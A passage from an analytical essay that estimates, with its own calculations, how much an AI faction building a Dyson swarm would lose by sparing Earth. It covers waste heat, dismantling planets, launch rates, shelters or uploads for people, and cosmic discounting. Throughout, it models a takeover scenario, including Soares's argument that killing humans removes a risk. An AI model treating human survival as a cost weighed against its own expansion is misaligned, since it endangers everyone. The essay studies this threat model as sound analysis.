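A gap in the swarm would restore Earth's daylight, but the swarm's waste heat would still reach the planet. Collectors turn sunlight into work, and nearly all of that work ends up as heat, which the swarm radiates as infrared. A complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would therefore send Earth about as much energy as the bare Sun does now, leaving the planet dark but not especially cold. Adding normal daylight through a gap would bring the total to about twice what Earth receives today. A simple balance of heat in and heat out gives a warming of roughly 50 to 60°C (own calculation, without climate feedbacks), which would kill most life on the surface.

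So a faction that wants people to survive has to keep the infrared off Earth. It could build a reflective ring about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth on the sunward side, with a central hole to let sunlight through. A swarm at Mercury's distance would look about 45 degrees wide from Earth, so the ring's diameter would have to be nearly as large as the Sun's, and the ring would need constant steering. But its area would be only 0.003% of the swarm's. If a square metre of ring takes as much work to build as a square metre of collector, building the ring would delay the faction by about 22 minutes (own calculation).

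A swarm outside Earth's orbit blocks no daylight, but its inner side radiates heat back toward Earth. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculated the temperatures for a swarm of solar panels and concluded that only one beyond Earth's orbit could both run efficiently and let life persist, and only if people had some way to control the planet's temperature. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports that a complete swarm there would warm Earth by 140°C. Peters also describes a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, which would turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3°C.

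Peters's partial swarm covers 22% of its sphere, according to pv magazine. A faction that stopped there to spare Earth would give up 78% of what a complete swarm of the same design could collect. That would put it 2.2 doublings, or over two years, behind a rival that completed its swarm (own calculation). Shielding Earth from a full-sized swarm might delay the faction by less than an hour. Peters was studying what solar panels would do to the climate, and didn't look for the most efficient way to protect it.

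### Earth's share of the rock and metal

Earth's mass is 5.97 × 10²⁴ kilograms. Whether that is a lot depends on what else the faction can use, so the table compares it with four totals (own calculations).

| Material the faction can use | Earth's share | Delay in doublings | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun and everything around it | 0.0003% | 0.000004 | 2 minutes |
| All eight planets | 0.22% | 0.0032 | 28 hours |
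| The rocky planets and 0.5% of the giant planets | 24% | 0.39 | 143 days |
| Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars only | 51% | 1.0 | 1 year |

The first row suits a faction that values mass of any kind. *On Eating the Sun* argues that a far more capable AI would want mass because the theoretical limits on a computer's speed and memory rise with the energy contained in its mass. The essay predicts that something will turn most of the Sun into machines within 10,000 years, and calls that estimate conservative. If the Sun's mass can be used, Earth's would add very little. But nobody has worked out how to take matter from the Sun quickly, and an industry that doubles every year would use up the planets long before 10,000 years.

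The second row counts the full mass of Jupiter and the other giant planets. Jupiter alone could make a solid shell more than five metres thick around the Sun at Earth's distance, according to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014). But most of that mass is hydrogen and helium, and builders would probably want heavier elements, as *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) points out. Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, rules out all four giants as building sites, partly because they contain so little metal or rock.

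If rock and metal made up just half a percent of the giant planets, a figure used here only for illustration, they would outweigh all four rocky planets together. That is why the third row comes out at 143 days instead of a year. Getting at this material would be slow, since most of it lies under thousands of kilometres of gas. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) repeats Dyson's estimate that taking apart and rearranging a planet of Jupiter's size would use 800 years of the Sun's entire output. A faction in a hurry would do much better to mine the giants' moons than the giants themselves.

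Earth holds just over half of the rock in the inner planets, so leaving it alone looks like a large loss, but that loss comes very late. A faction that leaves Earth alone grows just as fast as its rival until Mercury, Venus and Mars run out. The rival then gets one more doubling. The year's delay also assumes that rock is what limits the faction. The size of the swarm is more likely to limit an industry that runs on sunlight, and a swarm needs little rock.

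### Building the swarm from Mercury

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how to build a complete Dyson swarm using only the mass of Mercury, about an eighteenth of Earth's. The swarm would supply the power to launch probes to other galaxies. Epoch AI cites the paper as a striking example of exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics allows before anyone has the technology.

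In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power launchers that throw material into space, where factories make it into collectors. The collectors orbit the Sun at about Mercury's distance and beam power back to the planet, which lets the launchers throw more. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight reaches Mercury as usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and that half of the material is good enough for collectors. They also assume that each batch takes five years to process and put in place.

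On these assumptions, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of it disappears in the last four years. Going from one square kilometre of panels to a full sphere takes 55 doublings, so the average doubling time is about seven months (own calculation).

Nearly all of the 31 years comes from the five-year wait, which Armstrong and Sandberg chose as a cautious assumption. By the formula for waiting times given earlier, a faction that cut the wait to one year would grow more than three times as fast. Energy adds little to the time, because a collector this close to the Sun would return the energy used to lift its own raw material in less than three days (own calculation from Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions).

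The swarm would also be thicker than necessary. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to half a millimetre of iron. Armstrong and Sandberg call this ample and expect the actual collectors to be a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. The film alone would take about 0.1% of Mercury's mass (own calculation).

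Other designs need more material or start on another planet, but they too leave Earth in place. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015) cites an estimate that a sphere at Earth's distance would use up both Mercury and Venus. Smith prefers to start on Mars, which is cooler than Mercury and much easier for spacecraft to reach, though a collector there needs 23 times the area to gather as much energy.

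### Would Mercury melt?

The weak point of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan is heat. Toward the end, a large part of the Sun's output would be going into Mercury, a small planet that can lose heat only by radiating it. The 2026 essay *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculated that if all of the Sun's power reached Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would settle at about 97,000 kelvin (K), compared with less than 6,000 K for the surface of the Sun. The most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 K, and Mercury's own rock and iron melt at around 2,000 K.

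The launchers therefore have to run on much less power, which makes the 31-year schedule too short. The essay generously assumes that for every unit of energy that lifts material, only one more turns into heat. On that assumption, taking Mercury apart would take about 50 years at 4,000 K, about 850 years at 2,000 K, and more than 13,000 years at 1,000 K (own calculations by the essay's method). With Armstrong and Sandberg's own figure, where only a tenth of the power lifts material, each of these times could be up to nine times longer.

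Another critic argued online that the plan breaks the laws of physics, because mirrors and lenses cannot make a surface hotter than the Sun whose light they focus. This rule would cap the power that mirrors could deliver to Mercury at about 5 × 10²¹ watts (own calculation), but the plan calls for more than 10²⁴. Sandberg replied that he and Armstrong had not assumed that mirrors would focus sunlight on the planet. Solar panels would turn the light into electricity, which the swarm would transmit as something like a microwave beam.

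Sandberg is right that electricity from solar panels can run a furnace hotter than the Sun, because the panels release the rest of the energy as waste heat somewhere else. The plan is therefore physically possible until the power arrives. The power then turns into heat on the ground, and the first objection applies in full. Sandberg accepted that removing this heat is far from trivial and could slow things down if the mining is too concentrated.

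*Planetary Dismantlement*, an old mailing-list post, suggests getting around the problem by growing diamond-like stalks from the surface with radiators on top, so that the area giving off heat grows as the power rises. The 2026 essay considers launching from tungsten barges on a sea of lava, or tossing rock a few hundred metres up for passing satellites to catch. It expresses doubt about the barges and leaves open whether the satellites would be strong enough.

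The easiest way to avoid the heat problem is to take less of the planet. The energy needed falls almost in proportion to the material removed, so lifting 1% of Mercury at 2,000 K would take about 14 years instead of 850, and the 0.1% needed for a thin film would take less than a year and a half (own calculations, again by the essay's method). Most of the heat problem comes from making the swarm hundreds of times heavier than necessary.

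Sandberg now prefers light foil statites, which he says would leave Mercury intact because the largest asteroids would supply enough material. Sunlight can hold up a statite only if it weighs no more than about 1.5 grams per square metre, so a full sphere of them at Mercury's distance would weigh less than a tenth as much as Ceres, the largest asteroid (own calculation). Asteroids are also cold and far apart, so miners could work on many at once without overheating any of them. Sandberg is more worried that nobody has worked out how many of each kind of machine to build, and when.

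### What it takes to dismantle Earth

A faction that doesn't need Earth for its swarm might still want the planet's rock for something else, such as computers. The energy needed to take it apart seems manageable. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in 79 minutes. Earth takes about 2.2 × 10³² joules, or nearly seven days of the Sun's total output (own calculations, treating both as uniform balls). *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* also gives several days for Earth. Per kilogram, Earth takes seven times as much energy as Mercury.

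But a faction can't spend a week's worth of sunlight on Earth in a week, for the same reason that it can't do so on Mercury. Heat sets the pace, and here a bigger planet turns out to have no advantage. It has more surface to cool itself with, but its stronger gravity makes each ton harder to lift, and the two effects cancel exactly. If half of the power does the lifting and half becomes heat, the mass that can leave per second is

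3σT⁴ / Gρ

where T is here the surface temperature, σ is the constant that links temperature to radiated heat, G is the gravitational constant and ρ is the planet's density. Size drops out. Earth and Mercury have almost the same density, so at 2,000 K each would yield about 2.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms a year (own calculation). Ten years of this would strip the surface of every living thing and still remove only 0.04% of Earth, about as much material as the whole asteroid belt contains.

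At that stage, Earth's share of the inner planets' mass matters less than its share of the rate at which the faction can remove their rock. Mining Earth along with Mercury, Venus and Mars would supply rock about 29% faster than mining those three alone. If the faction also mined the Moon and Jupiter's four large moons, Earth would add only about 7% (own calculations). Earth's half of the inner planets' rock would decide the race only if the faction found a much better way to shed heat, or if the race went on for thousands of years.

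## How to price restraint while industry is still on Earth

A faction with no industry in space has to grow on Earth, where its solar panels compete with farms for land and its waste heat warms the air people breathe. To grow elsewhere, it has to launch machines on rockets, most of which it hasn't built yet. Earth's limits therefore constrain its growth before industry in space can take over. Restraint delays a faction that is finishing its swarm by only minutes or days, but it can delay a faction at this earlier stage by years.

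### Eight doublings on the ground

Industry would have to double its power supply 8.4 times to grow from today's 18 terawatts (TW) to the 6,000 TW that solar panels on all land could supply, and another 36 times to reach the Sun's whole output (own calculations). About a fifth of the doublings between today's industry and a complete Dyson swarm could therefore happen on Earth. A rival that uses the whole planet can do those eight doublings there, while a faction that spares Earth must do most of them elsewhere.

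The rival could exceed the power limit set by land area. Panels floating on the oceans would more than triple its power, and with fusion it would not need sunlight at all. Fusion plants could burn deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that the deuterium in seawater holds more than twenty million times as much energy as all the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. At 6,000 TW it would last about 80 million years (own calculation), so heat would limit a rival with fusion long before its fuel ran out.

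### How much heat Earth can take

Earth, like Mercury, can shed industrial waste heat only by radiating it into space. *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview by Rob Wiblin, describes waste heat as the hardest of Earth's physical limits to engineer around, and one that eventually pushes industry out into the solar system, which has about two billion times as much room to release heat.

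Today the effect is tiny. Sunlight heats Earth by about 238 watts per square metre, averaged over the whole surface, and human energy use adds 0.04. The greenhouse gases that people have emitted add 2.7, according to Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. They give a simple formula for the warming, ΔT, that comes from Q extra watts per square metre:

ΔT = 288 · [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

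Here 288 is Earth's average surface temperature in kelvin. The exponent is one quarter because a warm surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a little warming lets the planet shed much more heat. For small amounts, the formula gives about 0.3°C per watt.

That is too low because it leaves out feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. Somerville (2025), in *The Sixth Assessment Report of the IPCC*, reports a best estimate of 3°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. That doubling traps roughly 3.9 watts per square metre, so each watt per square metre eventually warms the planet by about 0.77°C. The table uses both figures and assumes the power comes from fusion or another source that adds new heat (own calculations).

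| Power used on Earth | Extra heat per square metre | Warming by the simple formula | Warming with feedbacks | Share of land if solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 TW (today) | 0.04 watts | 0.01°C | 0.03°C | 0.3% |
| 100 TW | 0.2 watts | 0.06°C | 0.15°C | 1.7% |
| 1,000 TW | 2 watts | 0.6°C | 1.5°C | 17% |
| 6,000 TW | 12 watts | 3.5°C | 9°C | 100% |

Too much warming would make the air so hot and humid that sweating could no longer cool people. Researchers measure this combination of heat and humidity with the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth. The usual theoretical limit for survival is a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C. Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, calculated that some regions would begin to cross this limit with about 7°C of global warming. With 11 or 12°C, most people now live in places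 that would cross it.

Serious harm starts earlier. Scientific American's *Heat and Humidity Are Already Reaching the Limits of Human Tolerance* describes later research finding that parts of the world would regularly exceed a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C at only 2.5°C above preindustrial temperatures. The heat waves that killed thousands of people in Europe in 2003 and Russia in 2010 never passed a wet-bulb temperature of 28°C. People also depend on other species for food, and Balbi and Lingam cite ecological models in which rapid warming of about 6°C is enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide.

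With climate feedbacks included, an industry using about 4,000 TW would warm Earth by 6°C, and about 8,000 TW would warm it by 12°C (own calculations). Shulman mentions a million watts per person as a level of energy use that Earth might sustain. For eight billion people, that is also 8,000 TW, which looks far too high unless the industry can cool the planet.

Nachtrieb and Smith set a much higher limit, the "Kelvin limit", at which waste heat brings Earth's surface to 100°C, the boiling point of water. By their formula this takes about 440,000 TW, starting from 255 kelvin, the temperature at which Earth as a whole radiates to space. Starting from the surface temperature instead halves the figure (own calculations). If energy use grew by 15% a year, as it has recently in data centres, they expect the world to reach the limit in 67 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their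 paper, points out that Earth would become uninhabitable for humans long before then. But something like the Kelvin limit is the relevant one for a rival that doesn't care about humans.

### Ways around the heat limit

Solar power also warms the planet, even though the sunlight would have reached Earth anyway, because dark panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam find that with perfect panels, this adds at most about 30% as much heat as burning fuel for the same power. Real panels can add much more. A bright desert reflects perhaps 35% of the sunlight that reaches it and a panel about 10%, so the panel absorbs an extra 25% but turns only 20% into electricity, warming the planet by more than the power it supplies. On dark forest the extra absorption might be only 5% (own illustration), but the faction would have to cut down the forest. Collecting sunlight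 in space and beaming the power down doesn't help either, because the beam adds energy that would not otherwise have reached Earth.

A sunshade would work better. To cancel the 12 watts per square metre from a 6,000 TW industry, the faction would have to block about 5% of Earth's sunlight. That would take a shade of roughly 6 million square kilometres between Earth and the Sun, which would weigh about 60 million tons at 10 grams per square metre (own calculation). That is far more than today's rockets could launch, but an industry hundreds of times the size of ours could manage it.

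The oceans also delay warming. If the top 70 metres of water absorbed all the heat, an industry that doubled every month would have warmed that water by only about 0.2°C by the time it reached 6,000 TW, because it would have been large for only a short time. One that doubled every year would have warmed it by up to 2.6°C (own calculations). So a very fast faction could exceed the safe level of heat if it moved its industry off Earth within months, but a slow one could not. No faction could do the same with land, because people would have nothing to eat once panels covered the farms.

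Timing matters for carbon dioxide too. At Binder's doubling times of 18 months for solar power with batteries and 11 months for fossil fuels, a faction that gave up fossil fuels from the start would take 3.8 years to grow from 18 to 100 TW instead of 2.2, a delay of about a year and a half before it even reached its limit. Burning coal all the way to 100 TW would emit about 290 billion tons of carbon dioxide, seven or eight years' worth of today's emissions, and warm the planet by only about 0.13°C. Burning it all the way to 6,000 TW would emit over seventy times as much (own calculations). A faction that wants people to survive therefore has little reason to give up coal on the first day, but it must do so before industry gets much larger.

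### What a 100-terawatt limit costs

A faction that stops at 100 TW on Earth would use more than five times as much power as the world uses today, and its solar panels would fit on about a quarter of the Sahara. Its rival has the same industry and the same doubling time T, but keeps growing until panels cover all the land. The rival therefore grows 60-fold past 100 TW, so the restrained faction seems to be log2(60) = 5.9 doublings behind.

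But a faction that stops growing on Earth can still grow in space. Suppose that the restrained faction immediately sends 1% of its industry into space, a seed of 1 TW, and that the seed doubles as fast as industry on Earth. By the time the rival has filled the land, 5.9 doublings later, the seed has grown to 60 TW. If the rival then sends 1% of its own 6,000 TW, which is also 60 TW, the two factions are level in space, because it makes no difference whether the sixtyfold growth happens before or after leaving Earth.

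The restrained faction's delay in doublings is therefore

d = (doublings the rival makes on the ground) − (doublings the seed makes in space in the same time)

and it falls anywhere between 0 and 5.9. If both factions have to wait until some later date for the technology to grow in space, the size of their seeds follows the capacity they have on Earth at that date. The restrained faction then falls behind by exactly as long as it waits, until the rival runs out of land. The table shows several cases (own calculations).

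| After one faction stops at 100 TW | Delay in doublings | Delay if T is one year | Delay if T is 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its seed starts at once and doubles as fast as industry on Earth | 0 | None | None |
| Neither faction can grow in space for the first 30 days | 0.08 or 1 | 30 days | 30 days |
| Both keep sending the same small share of their new equipment | 2.3 | 2.3 years | 70 days |
| Industry in space takes twice as long to double | 3.0 | 5.9 years | 6 months |
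| Neither can grow in space until the rival has filled the land | 5.9 | 5.9 years | 6 months |

In the third row, the rival expands on Earth and sends a little equipment to space the whole time. Its shipments grow with its industry on the ground, so it ends up with about five times as much in space as the restrained faction, assuming both send the same small share of their output. But once the restrained faction reaches its limit on Earth, it can put all its spare output into rockets and seeds. If it sends five times the rival's share, the delay disappears.

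The delay in the fourth row is as long in calendar time as in the fifth, but it amounts to only three doublings because each doubling in space takes twice as long. Even a small slowdown matters. If the doubling time T on Earth is one year and industry in space takes only 10% longer to double, the restrained faction would be seven months behind.

The exact limit matters less than it might seem. If the faction stopped at 1,000 TW, which solar panels in the world's deserts could supply, the rival would gain at most 2.6 doublings. Stopping at today's 18 TW would let the rival gain up to 8.4. A rival with fusion that kept growing until the oceans were close to boiling could make about 11 doublings past 100 TW (own calculations). It would need heat-tolerant machines and a strong reason to stay on a planet that was getting worse for them too.

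### How large a seed, and how soon

A faction could not send 1% of its industry into space on the first day. If the seed is a millionth the size of the industry that built it, it needs log2(1,000,000), or about 20, doublings to reach that industry's size. The rival faces the same problem when it later sends its own seed, so the race to a finished swarm can still end in a tie. Until then, nearly all industry is on Earth, where the rival has up to 60 times as much. With a doubling time of one year, a restrained faction that sent one such seed would have less than half of its rival's total capacity for about 25 years (own calculation), and it might not survive that long.

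The size of the seed depends on how much mass rockets can launch. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates how quickly launches could grow with Starship, the large reusable rocket SpaceX is developing. Starship should carry 150 to 200 tons to low orbit. By early 2026 it had flown 11 times, but SpaceX had not yet reused an upper stage. In Forethought's slow scenario, 18 Starships make 1,095 launches in 2031. In the fast scenario, SpaceX has built at least 48 Starships by early 2028, and each can fly once a day. Both scenarios assume no transformative AI, so a faction with an economy of robots could launch much more.

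The table converts launches into seeds using two rough assumptions. One is that landing a ton on the Moon takes ten times as many launches as putting it in low orbit, because the ships must refuel on the way. The other is that industry weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt of power, about the same as an orbital data centre in Forethought's slow scenario. A 100 TW industry would then weigh 4 billion tons. If industry weighed more per kilowatt, the seed would need to be heavier too (own calculations).

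| Seed landed on the Moon | Mass | Doublings to match a 100 TW industry |
|---|---|---|
| The factory in NASA's 1982 study | 100 tons | 25 |
| One millionth of the industry on Earth | 4,000 tons | 20 |
| A year of launches, slow scenario | 16,000 tons | 18 |
| A year of launches, fast scenario | 260,000 tons | 14 |
| A year of launches using 1% of 100 TW for fuel | 10 million tons | 9 |

Each tenfold increase in the seed saves 3.3 doublings. With a doubling time of one year, a faction that spends an extra year building ten times as many rockets comes out more than two years ahead. When doubling takes only a few months, the extra year loses more time than it saves, and the faction should send whatever it can right away. It can also get a larger seed from the same cargo by sending chips, motors and other complicated parts and making frames, cables and foundations from lunar rock. If only a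 tenth of the mass has to come from Earth, that saves another 3.3 doublings.

Energy is a small obstacle to putting solar panels in orbit. A Starship burns about 4,500 tons of oxygen and methane per launch, or roughly 330 megajoules of fuel for each kilogram it puts in low orbit. That is 25 times the energy needed to make a kilogram of steel. But a panel in a suitable orbit gets almost constant sunlight, and Forethought estimates that it produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. If a version of Binder's film for orbit also weighed 100 grams per square metre, it would take about three days to generate the energy used to make and launch it. The number of launches is a bigger obstacle, because putting 100 TW of such film into orbit would take more than 400,000 of them (own calculations).

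Computers would probably move first, since they mainly need power and cooling and can send their results back by radio. Forethought finds that getting rid of a data centre's heat in orbit is easier than people assume, with radiators making up 2 to 5% of the total cost. It also expects broken chips to go unreplaced because nobody would be there, but a faction with robots in orbit could replace them. Moving computers would take heat off Earth, but the faction would also need mines and factories in space for industry to grow there.

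Distance matters more as doubling gets faster. A trip to the Moon takes about three days, which is about a hundredth of a doubling when the doubling time T is a year and not quite half a doubling when T is a week. Mercury, which supplies the material in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for a swarm, is about 105 days away by the simplest direct route, or 0.3 doublings when T is a year and 15 when T is a week (own calculations). A spacecraft taking that route arrives at high speed and needs a lot of fuel to slow down. NASA's MESSENGER probe saved fuel by swinging past several planets on the way, and took six and a half years to settle into orbit around Mercury.

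A fast-growing faction would therefore do better to build up industry in Earth orbit and on the Moon first than to ship its first seed straight to Mercury and wait. It could then send a much larger expedition while the first factories kept growing. The rival eventually has to make the same journey, so the travel time puts the restrained faction behind only if that faction has nowhere else to grow in the meantime.

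### What people would get

"Sparing Earth" can mean anything from preserving the whole biosphere to saving a recording of everyone's brain. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, ranks three levels by how much an AI would have to give up. It would give up the least by scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs, known as uploads. It would give up more by keeping people physically alive in shelters, and the most by preserving Earth's environment. He counts uploading as death if the person would object to it even after thinking it over.

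Powering uploads of everyone would barely slow a faction down. If running a mind took 20 watts, as a human brain does, eight billion people would need 0.16 TW. A faction with 6,000 TW and a doubling time of one year would lose 20 minutes by giving that up (own calculation). This leaves out the time needed to invent brain scanning and scan everyone, which nobody knows how to estimate.

Growing food under lamps in a shelter takes a lot of power because plants turn so little light into anything edible. At 10 kilowatts per person for food, cooling and air, sheltering everyone alive would take 80 TW, or 1.3% of what a land-covering industry produces, and would put the faction about a week behind if T is a year. Building the shelters, at 10 tons of materials per person, would use less than a day of the industry's energy (own calculations, with round figures chosen for illustration). A shelter for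 a million people, enough to prevent extinction, would cause almost no delay.

Eighty terawatts is a small share of 6,000 but most of 100, so the faction would want to delay most of the shelters until its industry was large. But by then it would have covered much of the world's farmland. It would have to move people indoors about as fast as it took their fields, and any mistake in the schedule would kill a great many people.

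Keeping Earth habitable is a different kind of restraint, because the faction has to limit its own growth on the planet. Depending on the limit it chooses, it loses between zero and about six doublings, as the previous tables show. A faction that spares Earth in this sense might still take over every desert and leave people no say in what happens to the rest.

### When a month is the right answer

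Christiano's guess is closer to a month than a year, but he stresses that it depends heavily on how the takeoff goes. He thinks the views of people at MIRI, who expect much faster progress, imply hours or days. He considers wrecking the climate through rapid industrial growth a far more plausible danger to people than a Dyson swarm blocking the Sun. Burning the biosphere for energy would speed up development slightly, but he calls the gain a rounding error. All the living matter on Earth would yield about 20,000 exajoules, around 3% of what Nachtrieb and Smith count in remaining coal, oil and gas (own calculation), which supports his view.

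Greenblatt estimates a delay of under a month, and thinks it is very likely less than a year. His estimate is similar to Christiano's but is for a less demanding goal, keeping people physically alive, which might mean shelters on a ruined planet. Christiano's is for keeping the planet fit to live on. Neither publishes a calculation. For shelters, a month looks about right or even too long, since the rough estimate above comes to a week or so at yearly doubling.

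Leaving Earth habitable would delay a faction by no more than a month only if industry doubles very fast or moves into space very smoothly. In the worst case, neither faction can grow in space until the rival has filled the land, and the delay is 5.9 · T, where T is the doubling time. The delay then stays within a month if industry doubles in five days or less, and within Greenblatt's outer limit of a year if it doubles in about two months or less. Binder's power system doubles in about two weeks, which would leave the faction up to twelve weeks behind.

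With yearly doubling, Christiano's month is much harder to reach. The seed would have to start growing within a month of the faction reaching its limit on Earth, or start at once and take at most five days (1.4%) longer to double than industry on Earth (own calculations). New industry on the Moon would face unfamiliar ores, extreme temperatures and a shortage of spare parts, so its doubling time would almost certainly exceed that limit at first. A delay of several months to a few years seems more realistic for a faction in this position.

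The best reply is that the faction can see its limit coming. Growing from 18 to 100 TW takes 2.5 doublings, so a faction that doubles yearly has two and a half years to build rockets and set up its first lunar mines. If it is a superintelligence, it may also have finished most of the design work before its industry had grown much. Whether technology or industry comes first is a large part of what Christiano means by the way the takeoff goes. If the technology for growing in space is ready when the faction reaches its limit, the delay can be short even with yearly doubling. But if industry covers the deserts before anyone has built a working factory on the Moon, the restrained faction stays at 100 TW while its rival keeps doubling.

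Christiano's estimate of hours or days would hold on any path only if industry doubled in about half a day or less. At that speed, the faction would be using something like molecular manufacturing, and it would lose more than six doublings during a three-day trip to the Moon.

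## What the delay costs a faction that has no rival

A faction with no rivals can finish its Dyson swarm a few months late and still have the whole solar system, but it loses some resources in distant galaxies. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so every year some galaxies move beyond the reach of any spacecraft leaving Earth. Stars also burn fuel that the faction could have used. Bostrom (2003) writes in *Astronomical Waste* that "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms". If sparing Earth delays the first intergalactic probes by a month, they arrive everywhere a month late, when slightly less fuel is left.

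### Galaxies that slip out of reach

In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates how quickly the reachable universe shrinks. Light leaving Earth today can eventually reach any galaxy now within 16.5 billion light years, a region of about 20 billion galaxies. The region's radius shrinks by about one light year per year. Because a sphere's volume depends on the cube of its radius, the region loses about three parts in 16.5 billion of its volume each year, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. That is about three galaxies a year. Spacecraft slower than light can reach fewer galaxies, but at speeds above about 2% of the speed of light they lose nearly the same share each year.

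At this rate, a faction that waits a month loses one part in 60 billion of everything it could reach, and one that waits a day loses one part in 1.8 trillion (own calculations). Bostrom gives no yearly rate, but he says lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. This implies that a year's delay loses less than one part in a billion, which fits Ord's figure.

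Greenblatt's estimate for Redwood Research, well under one billionth, therefore holds up easily, because a faction would have to be delayed five years to lose a billionth. In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano put the gain from killing humans at between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. At Ord's rate, that range corresponds to delays of five years down to less than two days. Even in the worst case, where a faction that stops at 100 TW on Earth falls 5.9 years behind with yearly doubling, it loses only about one part in 850 million (own calculations).

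The fuel that stars burn during the delay adds little to the loss, unless the faction can use only starlight. The Sun has roughly five billion years left, so a year of its light is about one part in five billion of what remains, and counting it would about double the loss. But stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light over their whole lives. Ord points out that matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. A faction that could use matter this way would care mainly about lost mass, and the Sun radiates away only about seven parts in 100 trillion of its mass each year. That is some 3,000 times less than the share of galaxies lost to expansion each year (own calculations).

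Once the faction has the matter, it may have even less reason to hurry to use it. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, so a faction that wanted to compute as much as possible might collect its galaxies and then wait more than a trillion years for the universe to cool. Others have questioned whether waiting would help, and Ord warns that hardware may not work at such low temperatures.

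All of this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant. If it strengthened over time, it could eventually tear everything apart, even atoms. But that would be more than 100 billion years away (own calculation), even if dark energy departed from a constant by about 10%, roughly as much as measurements allowed when Ord wrote. If the acceleration stopped instead, no galaxy would be permanently out of reach, and other civilisations expanding from elsewhere might set the limit. If they surrounded the faction at a distance of a billion light years, and its ships travelled close to the speed of light, starting a month late would lose about one part in 8 billion (own calculation).

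### When safety costs more than time

A faction with no rival loses so little by waiting that almost anything else that affects the outcome matters more. Ord would accept a year's delay in exchange for spacecraft that were faster by one part in 5 billion, or for an equally small improvement in the chance of surviving until launch.

The same reasoning can count against humans. Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them is easier than guarding against everything they might create. For a patient faction, a one-in-60-billion chance of losing everything to a human-built rival is as bad as a month's delay. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggests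 assigning several superintelligent police to every person, which would still take very little energy.

That seems tolerable, but a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything would be as bad as five years of delay. Christiano was talking about serious inconvenience, which is much milder than losing everything. Still, a faction that expected to lose only a month by sparing Earth might care more about how well it could guard people than about the month.

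### An impatient AI

Ord's figure treats a galaxy reached in ten billion years as being worth as much as one reached tomorrow. An AI might not see it that way. Economists describe impatience with a discount rate, the percentage by which something loses value for each year it is postponed. If the rate is r, delaying everything by t years costs a share

1 − (1 − r)^t

of its value. At 1% a year, a month's delay costs 1 − 0.99^(1/12), or 0.08%. At 50% a year it costs 5.6%. The table compares these with the loss from cosmic expansion alone (own calculations).

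| Delay | No discounting | 1% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (a moving gap in a swarm at Mercury's distance) | 1 part in 260 trillion | 0.00002% | 0.001% |
| A day | 1 part in 1.8 trillion | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| A month | 1 part in 60 billion | 0.08% | 5.6% |
| A year | 1 part in 5 billion | 1% | 50% |
| 5.9 years (the worst case for a limit of 100 TW on Earth) | 1 part in 850 million | 5.8% | 98% |

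A discount rate of 1% a year would be ordinary for a human investor, but it makes the loss from a month's delay about 50 million times as large. Greenblatt's estimate assumes that a month's delay loses the AI not much more than one millionth of the value. The loss reaches one millionth at a discount rate of just 0.0012% a year, a rate that takes 58,000 years to halve the value of something (own calculation). Bostrom thinks delay would still waste an enormous amount of value under some degree of discounting, but discounting greatly weakens his case for putting safety before speed. At 1% a year, reducing risk by one percentage point would justify about one year of delay instead of ten million (own calculation).

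An impatient AI would also have different reasons to hurry. It would want its solar power and computers soon, and the expansion of the universe would be irrelevant to it. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light years away, and at a discount rate of 1% a year, anything that far off is worth practically nothing.

An AI that is too impatient won't want to build an industry. If its factories double every year and it discounts the future by 50% a year, it gains nothing by waiting for them to grow. At any higher discount rate, it would do better to use what it has immediately. So an AI that still prefers growth can lose at most 5.6% of everything it values from a month's delay when the doubling time is a year, and at most half when the doubling time is a month (own calculations). A faction that delayed by a month would also trail an equal rival's capacity by 5.6% in the first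 case and by half in the second, and competition can make even a patient AI act as though it were impatient.

Greenblatt adds that impatience makes a takeover less likely. A very impatient AI would put much less value on gains that came only after a long takeover, so it might prefer a deal with humans that benefited it sooner.

### Would an AI pay even a tiny price?

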